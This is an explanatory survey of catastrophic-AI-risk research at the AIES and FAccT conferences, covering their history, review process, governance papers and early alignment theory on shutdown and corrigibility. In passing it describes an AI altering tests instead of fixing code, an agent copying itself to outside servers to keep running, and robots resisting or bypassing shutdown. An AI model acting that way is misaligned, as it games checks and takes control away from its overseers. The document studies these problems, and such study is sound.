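# Catastrophic AI risk research at AI ethics and society conferences

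## What are AIES and FAccT, and what counts as catastrophic AI risk?

The two main peer-reviewed conferences on the ethics and social effects of artificial intelligence are AIES, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Both began in February 2018. Most of their papers are about systems already in use, such as hiring software, speech recognition and medical prediction. Fewer are about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, up to and including human extinction. The researchers most worried about such harm built their field largely outside universities, so their papers at AIES or FAccT have had to pass reviewers with different training and often different concerns.

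### The conferences

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) founded AIES. ACM SIGAI, the ACM's interest group on AI, announced it as a meeting place for computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, economists and others, and listed value alignment among its concerns, along with data bias, regulation and job losses. The first meeting, in New Orleans, sold out with more than 300 people registered, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). Its four program chairs each represented a field: Jason Furman for AI and jobs, Gary Marchant for law, Huw Price for philosophy and Francesca Rossi for AI. AIES still draws its chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy.

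FAccT had a narrower origin, in a series of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. It first met at New York University's law school under the name FAT*. The press release from FAT* (2018) announced 17 papers, six tutorials and over 450 expected attendees. One of the two best-paper awards went to a study of risk prediction in child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which suggests that the founders wanted research on systems that agencies were using and that had measurable effects on people. The conference affiliated with ACM in 2019 and took its present name in 2020.

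In FAccT's 2019 strategic plan, the executive committee defined the conference's core subject as sociotechnical problems with computational decision-making, meaning problems that arise from a technology together with the people and institutions around it. The committee wanted a "big tent" of methods and topics, but it required that the problems "be realistic over the near-term" and excluded work on purely hypothetical ones. This is an obvious hurdle for papers about extinction, though perhaps not a fixed one. The plan calls for a fresh look at least every five years, and the 2025 and 2026 program chairs invoke the big tent in their published accounts of reviewing without repeating the limit.

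The two programmes overlap a lot. The first day of AIES 2025 included a guide to resistance for tech workers and work on fairness in speech recognition and privacy in pregnancy ultrasound images. FAccT focuses more on measurement. Of the 325 papers it accepted in 2026, 115 had evaluation as their primary area, compared with 30 each for law and policy and for normative foundations. Both conferences draw academics from many disciplines, and FAccT also tries to attract practitioners and policymakers.

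The ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO) is a third, much smaller conference in the same family. It grew, by its own account, out of a reading group that Rediet Abebe and Kira Goldner started in 2016 on social uses of mechanism design, the mathematics of setting rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interest (auctions and school admissions are the standard examples). It first met in 2021, online. Its founding concern is access to opportunity for marginalised groups, and its audience includes economists and people who run the relevant services.

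AIES and FAccT have grown quickly. The best count across all three conferences is in *Whose Safety?*, for which Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the main-track papers of ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. The AIES (2025) program guide has the organisers' own figures for AIES, which do not always match that count.

| Year | AIES accepted, per AIES | AIES, per Silva and Oduro | FAccT, per Silva and Oduro | EAAMO, per Silva and Oduro |
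|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 71 | 68 | 70 | no conference |
| 2021 | 106 | 109 | 74 | 19 |
| 2022 | 79 | 105 | 174 | 21 |
| 2023 | 68 | 97 | 144 | 38 |
| 2024 | 150 | 150 | 167 | 13 |
| 2025 | 238 | 238 | 206 | 15 |

The gap in 2022 and 2023 probably comes from Silva and Oduro's method of scraping the proceedings, but they meant to leave out student papers and abstracts, so it is hard to be sure. The choice of count affects a topic's share of the programme. Ten papers on extreme risk at AIES in 2023 would be 10% by one count and 15% by the other. AIES also more than tripled in size in two years, so a rising number of papers on any topic may only mean a bigger conference.

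### How a paper gets in

The call for papers for AIES 2026, the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, describes a typical submission and review process. Authors registered a title and abstract by 14 May and uploaded an anonymized paper a week later. Reviewers and authors did not know each other's identities. A paper could run to ten two-column pages, including figures but not references. Authors could add a page on ethical considerations, their own background or possible harms from the work. They could also attach appendices, but reviewers did not have to read them, so a long causal argument about how AI might lead to disaster had to be convincing within the ten pages. Decisions were due on 16 July, eight weeks after the paper deadline.

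Authors could then publish an accepted paper in full in the proceedings, which makes it an archival paper, or print a one-page abstract with a link to the full text, which they had to keep online for at least two years. The second option exists because some journals refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings, and conference publication counts for less in law or philosophy than in computer science. Both options go through the same review. At FAccT, authors choose before review, and according to FAccT's author guide (2026), reviewers do not learn which option the authors chose.

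A search of conference proceedings alone would miss papers that appear only as abstracts. FAccT has few of these. Its program chairs (2025) accepted 218 papers, of which 206 went into the proceedings, 11 appeared as abstracts and one was withdrawn. EAAMO has a much larger share, with 16 of the 32 papers in its *Accepted Papers* for the fifth conference labeled "non-archival". These include a paper by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari on how weak AI safety regulation can backfire.

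AIES and FAccT have recently accepted about 30% of submissions. AIES took 238 of 748 papers in 2025, or 32%. FAccT took 27% that year and 33% in 2026, when FAccT's program chairs (2026) let authors revise and resubmit for the first time. Of the 325 papers FAccT accepted in 2026, 109 got in at the first round and 216 after revision. Each submission went to three reviewers and an area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends a decision. The program chairs acknowledged that the process was under strain, with some reviews lacking detail and some area chairs recommending rejection after positive scores. Acceptance therefore shows that a few people judged a paper good enough to publish, but not that they or the wider conference agreed with its conclusion.

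Much of the research on catastrophic risk circulates as preprints and forum posts, which are faster than conference papers and have no page limit. Silva and Oduro, drawing on earlier research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describe AI safety as a community that grew up mainly outside the academy, with its own terms and canon. They write as critics, but their description helps explain why researchers might still submit to a conference. Comments on a forum come from people who chose to read it, while a reviewer at AIES or FAccT may be a lawyer or sociologist who has never accepted the community's premises, doesn't know the author's name, and can reject the paper. Both conferences accept papers that are already public as preprints, so researchers don't need them for circulation, but publication there adds a stable, citable text to a literature that ethics researchers already read. Machine-learning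 conferences, where most peer-reviewed technical safety work appears, also provide a stable text, but their reviewers are less often from fields like sociology.

### The vocabulary of extreme risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, as would a worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to prevent its own overthrow forever. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that includes existential risk. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cut off a continent's electricity for a month would be catastrophic but not existential, because hundreds of thousands of people might die, yet the world could still recover.

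Misuse means that someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as when a terrorist group gets a chatbot's help in making a nerve agent. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems, which can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a software agent might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its operators cut off its access.

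Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers, users or society intend. In a small failure of alignment, a programming system rewarded for passing tests may learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Designers, users and society can also want different things. A model that does whatever its user asks is well aligned with the user, but this also makes it more useful to a terrorist group. Better alignment can therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI without reducing the risk of misuse, unless the designers' or society's intentions override the user's.

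A pathway analysis describes step by step how AI could lead to a catastrophe, stating each causal link. For example, shipping firms might let AI agents route cargo without human sign-off, and the staff who could do the job by hand might leave. The agents, all built on the same model, could then make the same error in the same week, bringing ports to a halt and causing food shortages. This format is useful because a critic can dispute one link, such as whether the firms would let all those people go, without having to dispute the whole account.

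The meaning of "catastrophic" is disputed. Silva and Oduro note that the safety frameworks published by leading AI companies converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for racial discrimination, however widespread, though Nvidia's has a provision for "unlawful discrimination at scale". Silva and Oduro argue that anti-Blackness, which served to justify slavery and colonialism, is a catastrophe in its own right, and that the current line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. A definition based on scale alone would not exclude anti-Blackness, but the companies exclude it by also requiring that the harm come from a dangerous capability of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time.

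### Two communities

People in the field speak of AI safety and AI ethics as two camps. AI safety centres on misalignment, misuse and extreme risk. Its members work on training methods, tests for dangerous abilities, methods for understanding how models work internally, and governance, often with money from the same few funders. AI ethics centres on harms to people and groups from AI in use. It grew out of studies that documented discrimination in face analysis, health care and web search, and FAccT became one of its main institutions. The camps share some interests, such as human oversight and the opacity of models, and many researchers belong to both. Shalaleh Rismani, for instance, helped write a taxonomy of sociotechnical harms for AIES in 2023 and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026. Atoosa Kasirzadeh worked on that report and on a taxonomy of language-model risks published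 at FAccT in 2022. So a paper's vocabulary or conference is weak evidence of which camp, if any, its authors would claim.

### Mention, analysis and priority

A paper mentions extreme risk if the subject comes up at all. For example, the introduction to an audit of hiring software might note that some scientists fear human extinction, without discussing it further. A paper analyzes extreme risk if it examines how the harm might come about, how likely it is, or what would prevent it. A paper argues for priority if it claims that extreme risk should receive money, attention or regulation ahead of other harms.

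These are distinct, though easily confused. A researcher can analyse a route to catastrophe carefully and conclude that the danger is overstated, or argue for or against priority without examining a single causal step. Titles often don't show which kind of paper a reader has found. "The Reality of AI and Biorisk", in FAccT's 2025 *List of accepted papers*, evidently analyses an extreme risk, but its title doesn't show whether it argues for giving that risk more attention or less. The same list includes "Rethinking AI Safety", by Juana Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing, which draws on the history of road and driver safety. EAAMO accepted a paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge that, judging by its title, is about how companies use the language of AI safety against regulation. A keyword search for "AI safety" would group the last two with a paper on rogue superintelligence.

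Silva and Oduro come closest to separating these things systematically. They had a language model read each title and abstract and score how central safety was to the paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to others, and 3 for the primary goal. They then dropped the papers that scored 1. This removes passing mentions but doesn't isolate analysis of catastrophe, because a paper on the inner workings of language models can have safety as its primary goal without ever describing a disaster. The method also doesn't address priority.

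The score was also the least reliable of their labels. A second model agreed with the first on whether to keep a paper in 85% of cases, but most papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A statistic less sensitive to uneven category sizes gave 0.79, and one of the two researchers checked 34 disagreements by hand and sided with the first model in 29. The models and researchers read only titles and abstracts, so an extinction scenario discussed only in the body of a paper could not affect its score.

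## What did AIES accept on long-term AI governance in 2018–2020?

AIES held a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence" at Tulane University on its first evening, 1 February 2018, before any paper session. In 2020, it published several papers from its third meeting on how to govern very advanced AI, nearly all by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. Most of these papers are about which institutions or incentives would leave the world better prepared for powerful AI, and few describe a catastrophe in detail.

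### The first programme

AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors, two of which existed largely to reduce risks to civilisation. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is a charity that supports research on technologies that might threaten humanity's long-term survival. The Future of Life Institute, another charity, argued in its entry that with technologies as powerful as nuclear weapons or future AI, planning ahead is better than learning from mistakes. The other sponsors were DeepMind's ethics unit, IBM, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane. The sponsors' money supported PhD students, invited speakers and social events, and lowered the registration fee. Nothing in the guide suggests that sponsors influenced the choice of papers.

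The 44 members of the programme committee had a say in what was accepted. They included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known academics to warn about losing control of AI; Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind; and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most of the other members were philosophers such as Shannon Vallor and Patrick Lin, lawyers such as Deven Desai and Andrew Keane Woods, or computer scientists with no particular interest in extinction risk. Shalaleh Rismani, who has since worked in both AI safety and AI ethics, was an additional reviewer. A paper on long-term risk could well have reached someone who knew that literature, but the guide doesn't list who reviewed each paper.

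The opening panel was less focused on superintelligence than its title suggests. The organisers' description does not mention superhuman intelligence again and instead repeats the conference's general concerns, such as bias and job losses. The panellists were the philosopher Paula Boddington, the economist Jason Furman, the computer scientist Peter Stone and Wendell Wallach, who writes on machine morality.

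Much of what followed was about AI already in use. On the Friday morning, a session on value alignment, which included Ryan Carey's paper on AI systems that resist correction, came directly before one on bias and fairness. The four fairness papers covered bias in text classification, mathematical fairness criteria, a way of training decision trees to be less biased, and detecting bias in models whose workings are hidden. That afternoon Carol Rose, who ran the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spoke on civil rights and whether law can keep pace with technology. In her abstract, she asked both what society should do with AI and who gets to decide. Rediet Abebe, a founder of the reading group behind EAAMO, had a student poster on access to opportunity.

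dblp's *AIES 2018*, a page on a computer science bibliography site, lists 57 papers and abstracts in the main part of the proceedings. Only about four are squarely about long-term or very large-scale risk. These are Carey's paper, two by Matthijs Maas and Ross Gruetzemacher, and one on the rhetoric of an AI race by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which shared the best-paper award. That is a small share of the programme, but the award shows that at least some of the organisers thought highly of this kind of work.

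### Accidents that nobody can design out

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applies sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI. Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

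A system is prone to normal accidents when it is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, operators can't directly observe how the parts interact, so they have to infer what is happening from the system's overall behaviour. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between parts, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, for example, a valve stuck open while the control panel suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the cooling water the reactor needed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department rarely stops classes in another.

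Maas argued that many AI systems have both properties, perhaps to a greater degree than nuclear plants. Ordinary software already averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. With machine learning, it may also be unclear whether a failure came from a faulty sensor, skewed training data, a virus or an input designed to fool the system. Airlines learn a lot from planes that almost collide, but this opacity means an operator may not recognize a near miss in a neural network, so the first visible failure could be a large one.

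Coupling is tightest where AI systems act on one another at machine speed, as in high-frequency trading or cyberwarfare. A person watching these systems may not have time to stop them. Adding automatic safeguards doesn't necessarily help, because each safeguard is another part that can fail or react unexpectedly, and people who trust the safeguards may take more risks. Maas cited the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. Their human operators were nominally in control but habitually approved what the system recommended.

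Incentives make the technical problem worse. A developer close to a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident secret to avoid revealing how its system works. Rival militaries have even less reason to share such information, and more reason to deploy a system before testing it properly. The extreme case is a "flash war", in which opposing systems escalate a conflict the way trading algorithms have crashed markets.

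Maas allowed for exceptions. Courts that use biased algorithms in sentencing do harm, but they work slowly enough that someone could in principle find the error. In health care and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, so companies might share lessons even with competitors. Maas thus compares algorithmic bias with military escalation by how fast errors spread and whether anyone has time to catch them.

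The main lesson for governance is that regulators shouldn't rely on keeping a human in the loop, because that person may have no real power to prevent an accident and may just take the blame for it, a role the researcher Madeleine Elish has called a "moral crumple zone". Maas suggested that regulators look for ways to slow systems down, make them less opaque, or limit what they may do outside the settings they were built for. Regulators could also require companies to share incident reports, and encourage different AI designs so that one flaw doesn't bring down every system at once. He described these ideas as largely speculative.

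Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, dispute Perrow's theory. They argue that training and a strong safety culture can keep complex, tightly coupled systems safe for decades. If they are right, "inevitable" is too strong a word for AI accidents. Even if Perrow is right, his argument doesn't show how large the accidents will be, and an inevitable failure could still be minor. The argument is useful at a conference like AIES because it doesn't depend on superintelligence, so a lawyer who finds a machine takeover implausible can still accept that a network of narrow systems might fail badly.

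People on both sides of the safety and ethics divide now often draw on accident research. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) used system safety, an engineering field that has studied accidents in automated systems for decades, to draw seven lessons for preventing harm. Roel Dobbe had earlier helped write the 2018 report of the AI Now Institute, which is best known for work on present harms. Dobbe's emphasis differs from Maas's, since system safety is about how to control hazards and normal accident theory is about the limits of control.

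Gruetzemacher contributed only a one-page abstract and a talk. The abstract builds on the "wicked problem", a term planning theorists introduced in 1973 for problems that are each unique and have only better or worse solutions, not true or false ones. In a "super wicked" problem, of which climate change is the standard example, time is also running out, no central authority is in charge, the people trying to solve the problem also cause it, and they give too little weight to the future. Abel (2018), in *AAAI 2018 Notes*, recorded that the talk classed the militarisation of AI and its economic effects as super wicked, and put artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities) in a class beyond that. Algorithmic accountability, one of the topics FAccT is named after, ranked lowest, as an "ancillary" problem that was merely wicked. Gruetzemacher thought these problems were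 entangled, so policymakers couldn't deal with them one at a time. The scheme is a useful warning against simple fixes, but it offers little guidance on what to do instead.

### The 2020 cluster

The first spotlight session of the second meeting, in Honolulu in 2019, also included a paper by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts on competition between AI developers, according to dblp's *AIES 2019*. But the largest group of early governance papers came at the New York meeting in February 2020.

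The conference's stated concerns had shifted slightly by 2020. The chairs' preface to that year's proceedings, available on Springer Professional, adds surveillance, inequality, power relations, and "safety and security" to the 2018 list and drops value alignment. The five keynotes listed in dblp's *AIES 2020* include Charlton McIlwain on race and computing and Anita Gurumurthy on AI and development in the global South. None of the five titles suggests a talk on extreme risk.

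Five accepted papers from that year deal with the governance of advanced AI or with how to think about its long-term effects. Three print the AIES 2020 reference on their first page. The preprints of the other two, on windfall profits and public opinion, don't, but both appeared in the same proceedings. (A sixth paper, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, asks when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders.)

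All five papers have at least one author from Oxford or Cambridge, and four have one from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or the governance centre it housed. The institute, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a leading centre for existential risk research until it closed in 2024. Maas and Gruetzemacher returned from 2018 as co-authors, and so did Avin, who had been on the first programme committee. AIES had therefore become a regular outlet for this small network, but that does not mean interest in long-term governance had spread among people who submit to AIES in general.

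### Sharing the profits

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) consider the possibility that a few companies will earn enormous profits from AI while many people lose their jobs. They propose that AI companies promise now, while such profits are still unlikely, to give away a large part of them. The link to catastrophe is indirect. People who receive some of the gains may be less inclined to support drastic or violent political change, so the money could help keep societies stable while their economies change very quickly.

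The clause works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. The thresholds depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so they rise as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The table shows how the company's payment is calculated.

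| Profit as a share of world product | Rate | Company's profit in this slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | nothing |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away a little under 10% of its profit and keep more than $4.5 trillion. Because no rate exceeds 50%, it would always gain by earning more. The 1% rate is mainly meant to test the arrangement before large sums are at stake. A company could plausibly earn enough for that rate to apply, even without a breakthrough in AI. The oil company Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in 2022, or roughly 0.16% of gross world product.

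O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a company might sign because the promise costs little when the windfall is unlikely. They supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. After discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, around 60% more than the largest corporate donor, Gilead Sciences, gave in cash in 2015. The estimate is sensitive to the discount rate and rises to about $1 billion at exactly 10%, but that is still small for a company with a real chance of earning trillions.

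The same reasoning supports the legal case for the clause. American courts generally let directors give company money to charity if the decision was reasonable when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked like ordinary pay at the time but later brought in more than $5.3 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing windfall profits might be better overall than the clause, but pointed out that the clause needs the consent of individual companies rather than political majorities, and that it could send money across borders, which most taxes don't. Their answer to the worry about evasion is weaker. Signing costs a company little because it will probably never have to pay, but a company that did have to pay would owe hundreds of billions of dollars and could hire very good lawyers to avoid paying.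 They hoped that careful drafting would close the loopholes, but conceded that the clause probably couldn't stop a company determined to break its word. They also left open who would distribute the money.

The clause was still only a proposal three years later. *Democratising AI* (2023), which shares two authors with the original paper, presents it as a middle way in case taxation falls short. The closest example in practice was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, announced in March 2019 and dropped when the company restructured in October 2025. Its removal supports the worry that companies will abandon such promises once large sums are at stake.

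### One world body or many?

At the 2018 governance session, two of the four talks proposed new bodies to coordinate AI policy. When the audience asked about scattered regulation, Maas replied, according to Abel's record, that early global regulation relies too heavily on a single approach, and that its failure could turn people against later attempts. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) developed this argument using the history of international institutions.

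"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" treats centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. The central AI body it considers might cover only high-risk uses of AI, such as cyberwarfare or autonomous weapons, or machines that outperform people at every task. It might also control inputs such as computing power.

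History gives some support to a central body. A powerful institution can prevent agreements from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, to protect the ozone layer, and governments took decades to fix the conflict. Poorer countries and civil society groups also find it easier to take part in one forum than in many.

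However, central bodies are slow to create and hard to change. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to come into force. Trade talks took eight months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 parties in the round that began in 1986. AI could easily change beyond recognition in that time. Central bodies also face a trade-off between how many countries join and how much those countries agree to do. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

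Cihon and colleagues found that some considerations count both for and against a fragmented system. States in such a system can "forum shop", taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Powerful countries have used this to get their way on intellectual property, but campaigners also used it to win a ban on landmines when official talks stalled. Separate bodies can sometimes coordinate without a central authority, although in trade this took decades.

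They concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether one exists, and that a badly designed one could be worse than none because it would block better attempts. They expected fragmentation to continue and wanted someone to monitor whether different bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps, such as the lack of any clear international law on AI-enabled cyberwarfare. This is sensible, but if an AI catastrophe could come quickly, waiting to see whether the existing bodies organise themselves is risky, and the paper doesn't fully address that risk.

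The forecast of fragmentation has held up well, as several international initiatives have followed and none is a central regulator. In 2020 a group of governments launched the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a French and Canadian proposal that Cihon and colleagues discussed. Since then governments have held a series of AI summits, the Council of Europe has opened an AI treaty for signature, and the United Nations has created a scientific panel.

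### Asking the public and rehearsing the future

Both the Windfall Clause and the institutional proposals depend on what voters and leaders will accept. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov in June 2018. They found that 82% of respondents agreed that AI or robots need careful management. Each respondent then saw five of 13 possible problems and rated how likely each was to affect many people within ten years and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it.

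The people surveyed rated all 13 problems as important, with data privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation highest. They had most likely heard of these four from the news, since Facebook's Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal was only a few months old. Hiring bias and value alignment were both in a middle group. The problems people thought least likely included bias in criminal justice and a failure of critical AI systems that might kill at least 10% of humanity. So the public's ranking doesn't match the division between AI ethics and AI safety.

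The rating for mass death is hard to interpret. Respondents rated it slightly less important than value alignment, which was illustrated in the survey with AI "physically harming people". Zhang and Dafoe suggested that respondents were allowing for how unlikely the disaster seemed, since killing a tenth of humanity would obviously be worse. That seems right, so the survey doesn't measure how much people would care about such a disaster if they thought it likely. Respondents also answered four years before ChatGPT was released.

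Trust in institutions was low. Half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, and 49% had that much confidence in the US military. For managing AI, 41% trusted technology companies and only 26% trusted the federal government. This is a problem for most governance proposals, because a voluntary promise relies on AI companies and a tax relies on the government, and most Americans trusted neither. However, trust in particular institutions didn't predict support for developing AI.

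In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) used a game to try to learn how leaders would behave under pressure, which surveys can't show. They had tested the game at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 players. In the looser version, players choose roles such as a president or the head of a company. They negotiate and take public and secret actions, and a facilitator tells them how the world has changed. Each turn represents a year or two. One game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income, and reports that someone had built artificial general intelligence. Sources were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

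The more structured version has eight players, two each representing the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each organisation has a limited supply of AI talent, which its players assign to research or products. They then roll one die per unit of talent to see whether a project succeeds. A technology tree shows which discoveries lead to others, and a measure called "world chaos" rises as AI causes instability or distracts governments from other problems.

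Avin and colleagues noticed two patterns. Players often needed to cooperate on safety and limit destabilising uses of AI for everyone to reach a good outcome. But in almost every game, they also kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. This suggests that leaders might see the need for restraint and still not slow down.

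The game's results are more useful as hypotheses, or as training, than as forecasts. Earlier research had found that people who act out a conflict predict the real decisions better than people who only think about it, but that research covered single disputes, not decades of technological change. Avin and colleagues had also played few games with the structured version. The facilitator decides much of what happens, the timeline is deliberately fast, and rewarding research with new powers encourages players to do more of it. The designers also acknowledged that every player plays someone powerful, so the game leaves out the people on whom AI systems are used. Under the name Intelligence Rising, the game had been run with facilitators 43 times by 2024, when its designers published a longer account of what players do.

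### What "near-term" and "long-term" conceal

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, addressed the division in the field directly. At the time, people spoke of "near-term" researchers, who worked on problems like bias and privacy, and "long-term" researchers, who worked on superintelligence. Some in the first group called long-term concerns a distraction, and some in the second thought that their problems dwarfed everything else. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels run together four separate questions:

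- Capabilities: is the research about today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: is it about effects now or far in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the research give priority to effects on a very large scale?

Each of these is a spectrum, and a project can fall at different points on each. For example, a study of how today's algorithms could make inequality permanent is about current capabilities but distant impacts. It is neither near-term nor long-term in the usual sense, so both groups might neglect it. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in this area.

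The labels also lead people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superintelligence soon, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require superintelligence to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything.

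Prunkl and Whittlestone traced much of the conflict between near-term and long-term AI research to a tension between certainty and extremity, because the problems that might be worst for humanity tend to be the least understood. Someone who wants firm evidence will therefore tend to choose different work from someone who wants to prevent the largest possible harm, even if they agree on the facts. Researchers may also disagree about whether future people count as much as those alive today, or how fast AI will improve. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked them to state such assumptions openly and to say whether "long-term" refers to the technology or its effects.

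The four dimensions describe the disagreement more clearly than the two labels, but they don't reduce it. A researcher can accept all four and still think extinction scenarios are too speculative to fund. The scheme also has no dimension for who suffers the harm, a question that is central for critics such as Silva and Oduro. Prunkl and Whittlestone mentioned a duty to the worst off, but only as one belief that might guide research.

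*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's digest of recent research, includes an early and sympathetic summary of the paper that calls the divide artificial. But it also credits the paper with a "helpful distinction between near- and long-term", and defines the two terms in much the way that Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted people to abandon. The labels have since become less common, but mostly because people now say "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which group together at least as many different questions.

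## How did alignment theory enter an ethics conference?

Researchers brought alignment theory to AIES by connecting it to subjects the conference already welcomed, namely economics, contract law and machine ethics (the study of how to build machines that act morally). The theory's basic models had appeared at machine-learning and AI conferences in 2016 and 2017. In 2018, Ryan Carey's paper on resistance to shutdown appeared at AIES alongside papers on ethical robots and on how machines could learn norms. In 2019, according to dblp, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who had helped develop the theory, gave an invited talk on specifying AI objectives. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, was one of the three editors of the 2019 proceedings and had two alignment papers in them.

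These papers rarely mention human extinction, and most of their results would hold for systems that could do only modest damage.

### Why a robot might accept being switched off

An AI system with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different kind of system, using a game between a person and a robot to describe it. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, the formula that scores each outcome. The robot therefore has to work out what the person wants from what she does. Researchers call this game CIRL.

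In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore has an incentive to teach the robot. Earlier methods did not account for this incentive because they assumed that the person the robot watched acted as if alone.

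Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot with a plan can carry it out immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she knows what she wants, she will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Compared with acting immediately, the robot gains 6 by leaving the off switch alone. The paper proves that waiting is never worse when the person is rational, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

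The gain from waiting shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If she chose wrongly 10% of the time, waiting would still be worth 5.7, but at an error rate above about 46% the robot would do better to go ahead without her. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and it will bypass a person who might make even a rare mistake. This is sometimes the right behaviour, as when a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool doesn't let the child switch it off.

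Both papers mention long-term dangers. The off-switch paper quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning about machines that think more intelligently than people, and the CIRL paper cites Nick Bostrom on the future of humanity before turning to self-driving cars and personal assistants. The same mathematics applies to the long-term dangers and to these everyday uses.

### How a bug breaks the result

A system is "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants can still fail to be corrigible if its programmers have made a mistake.

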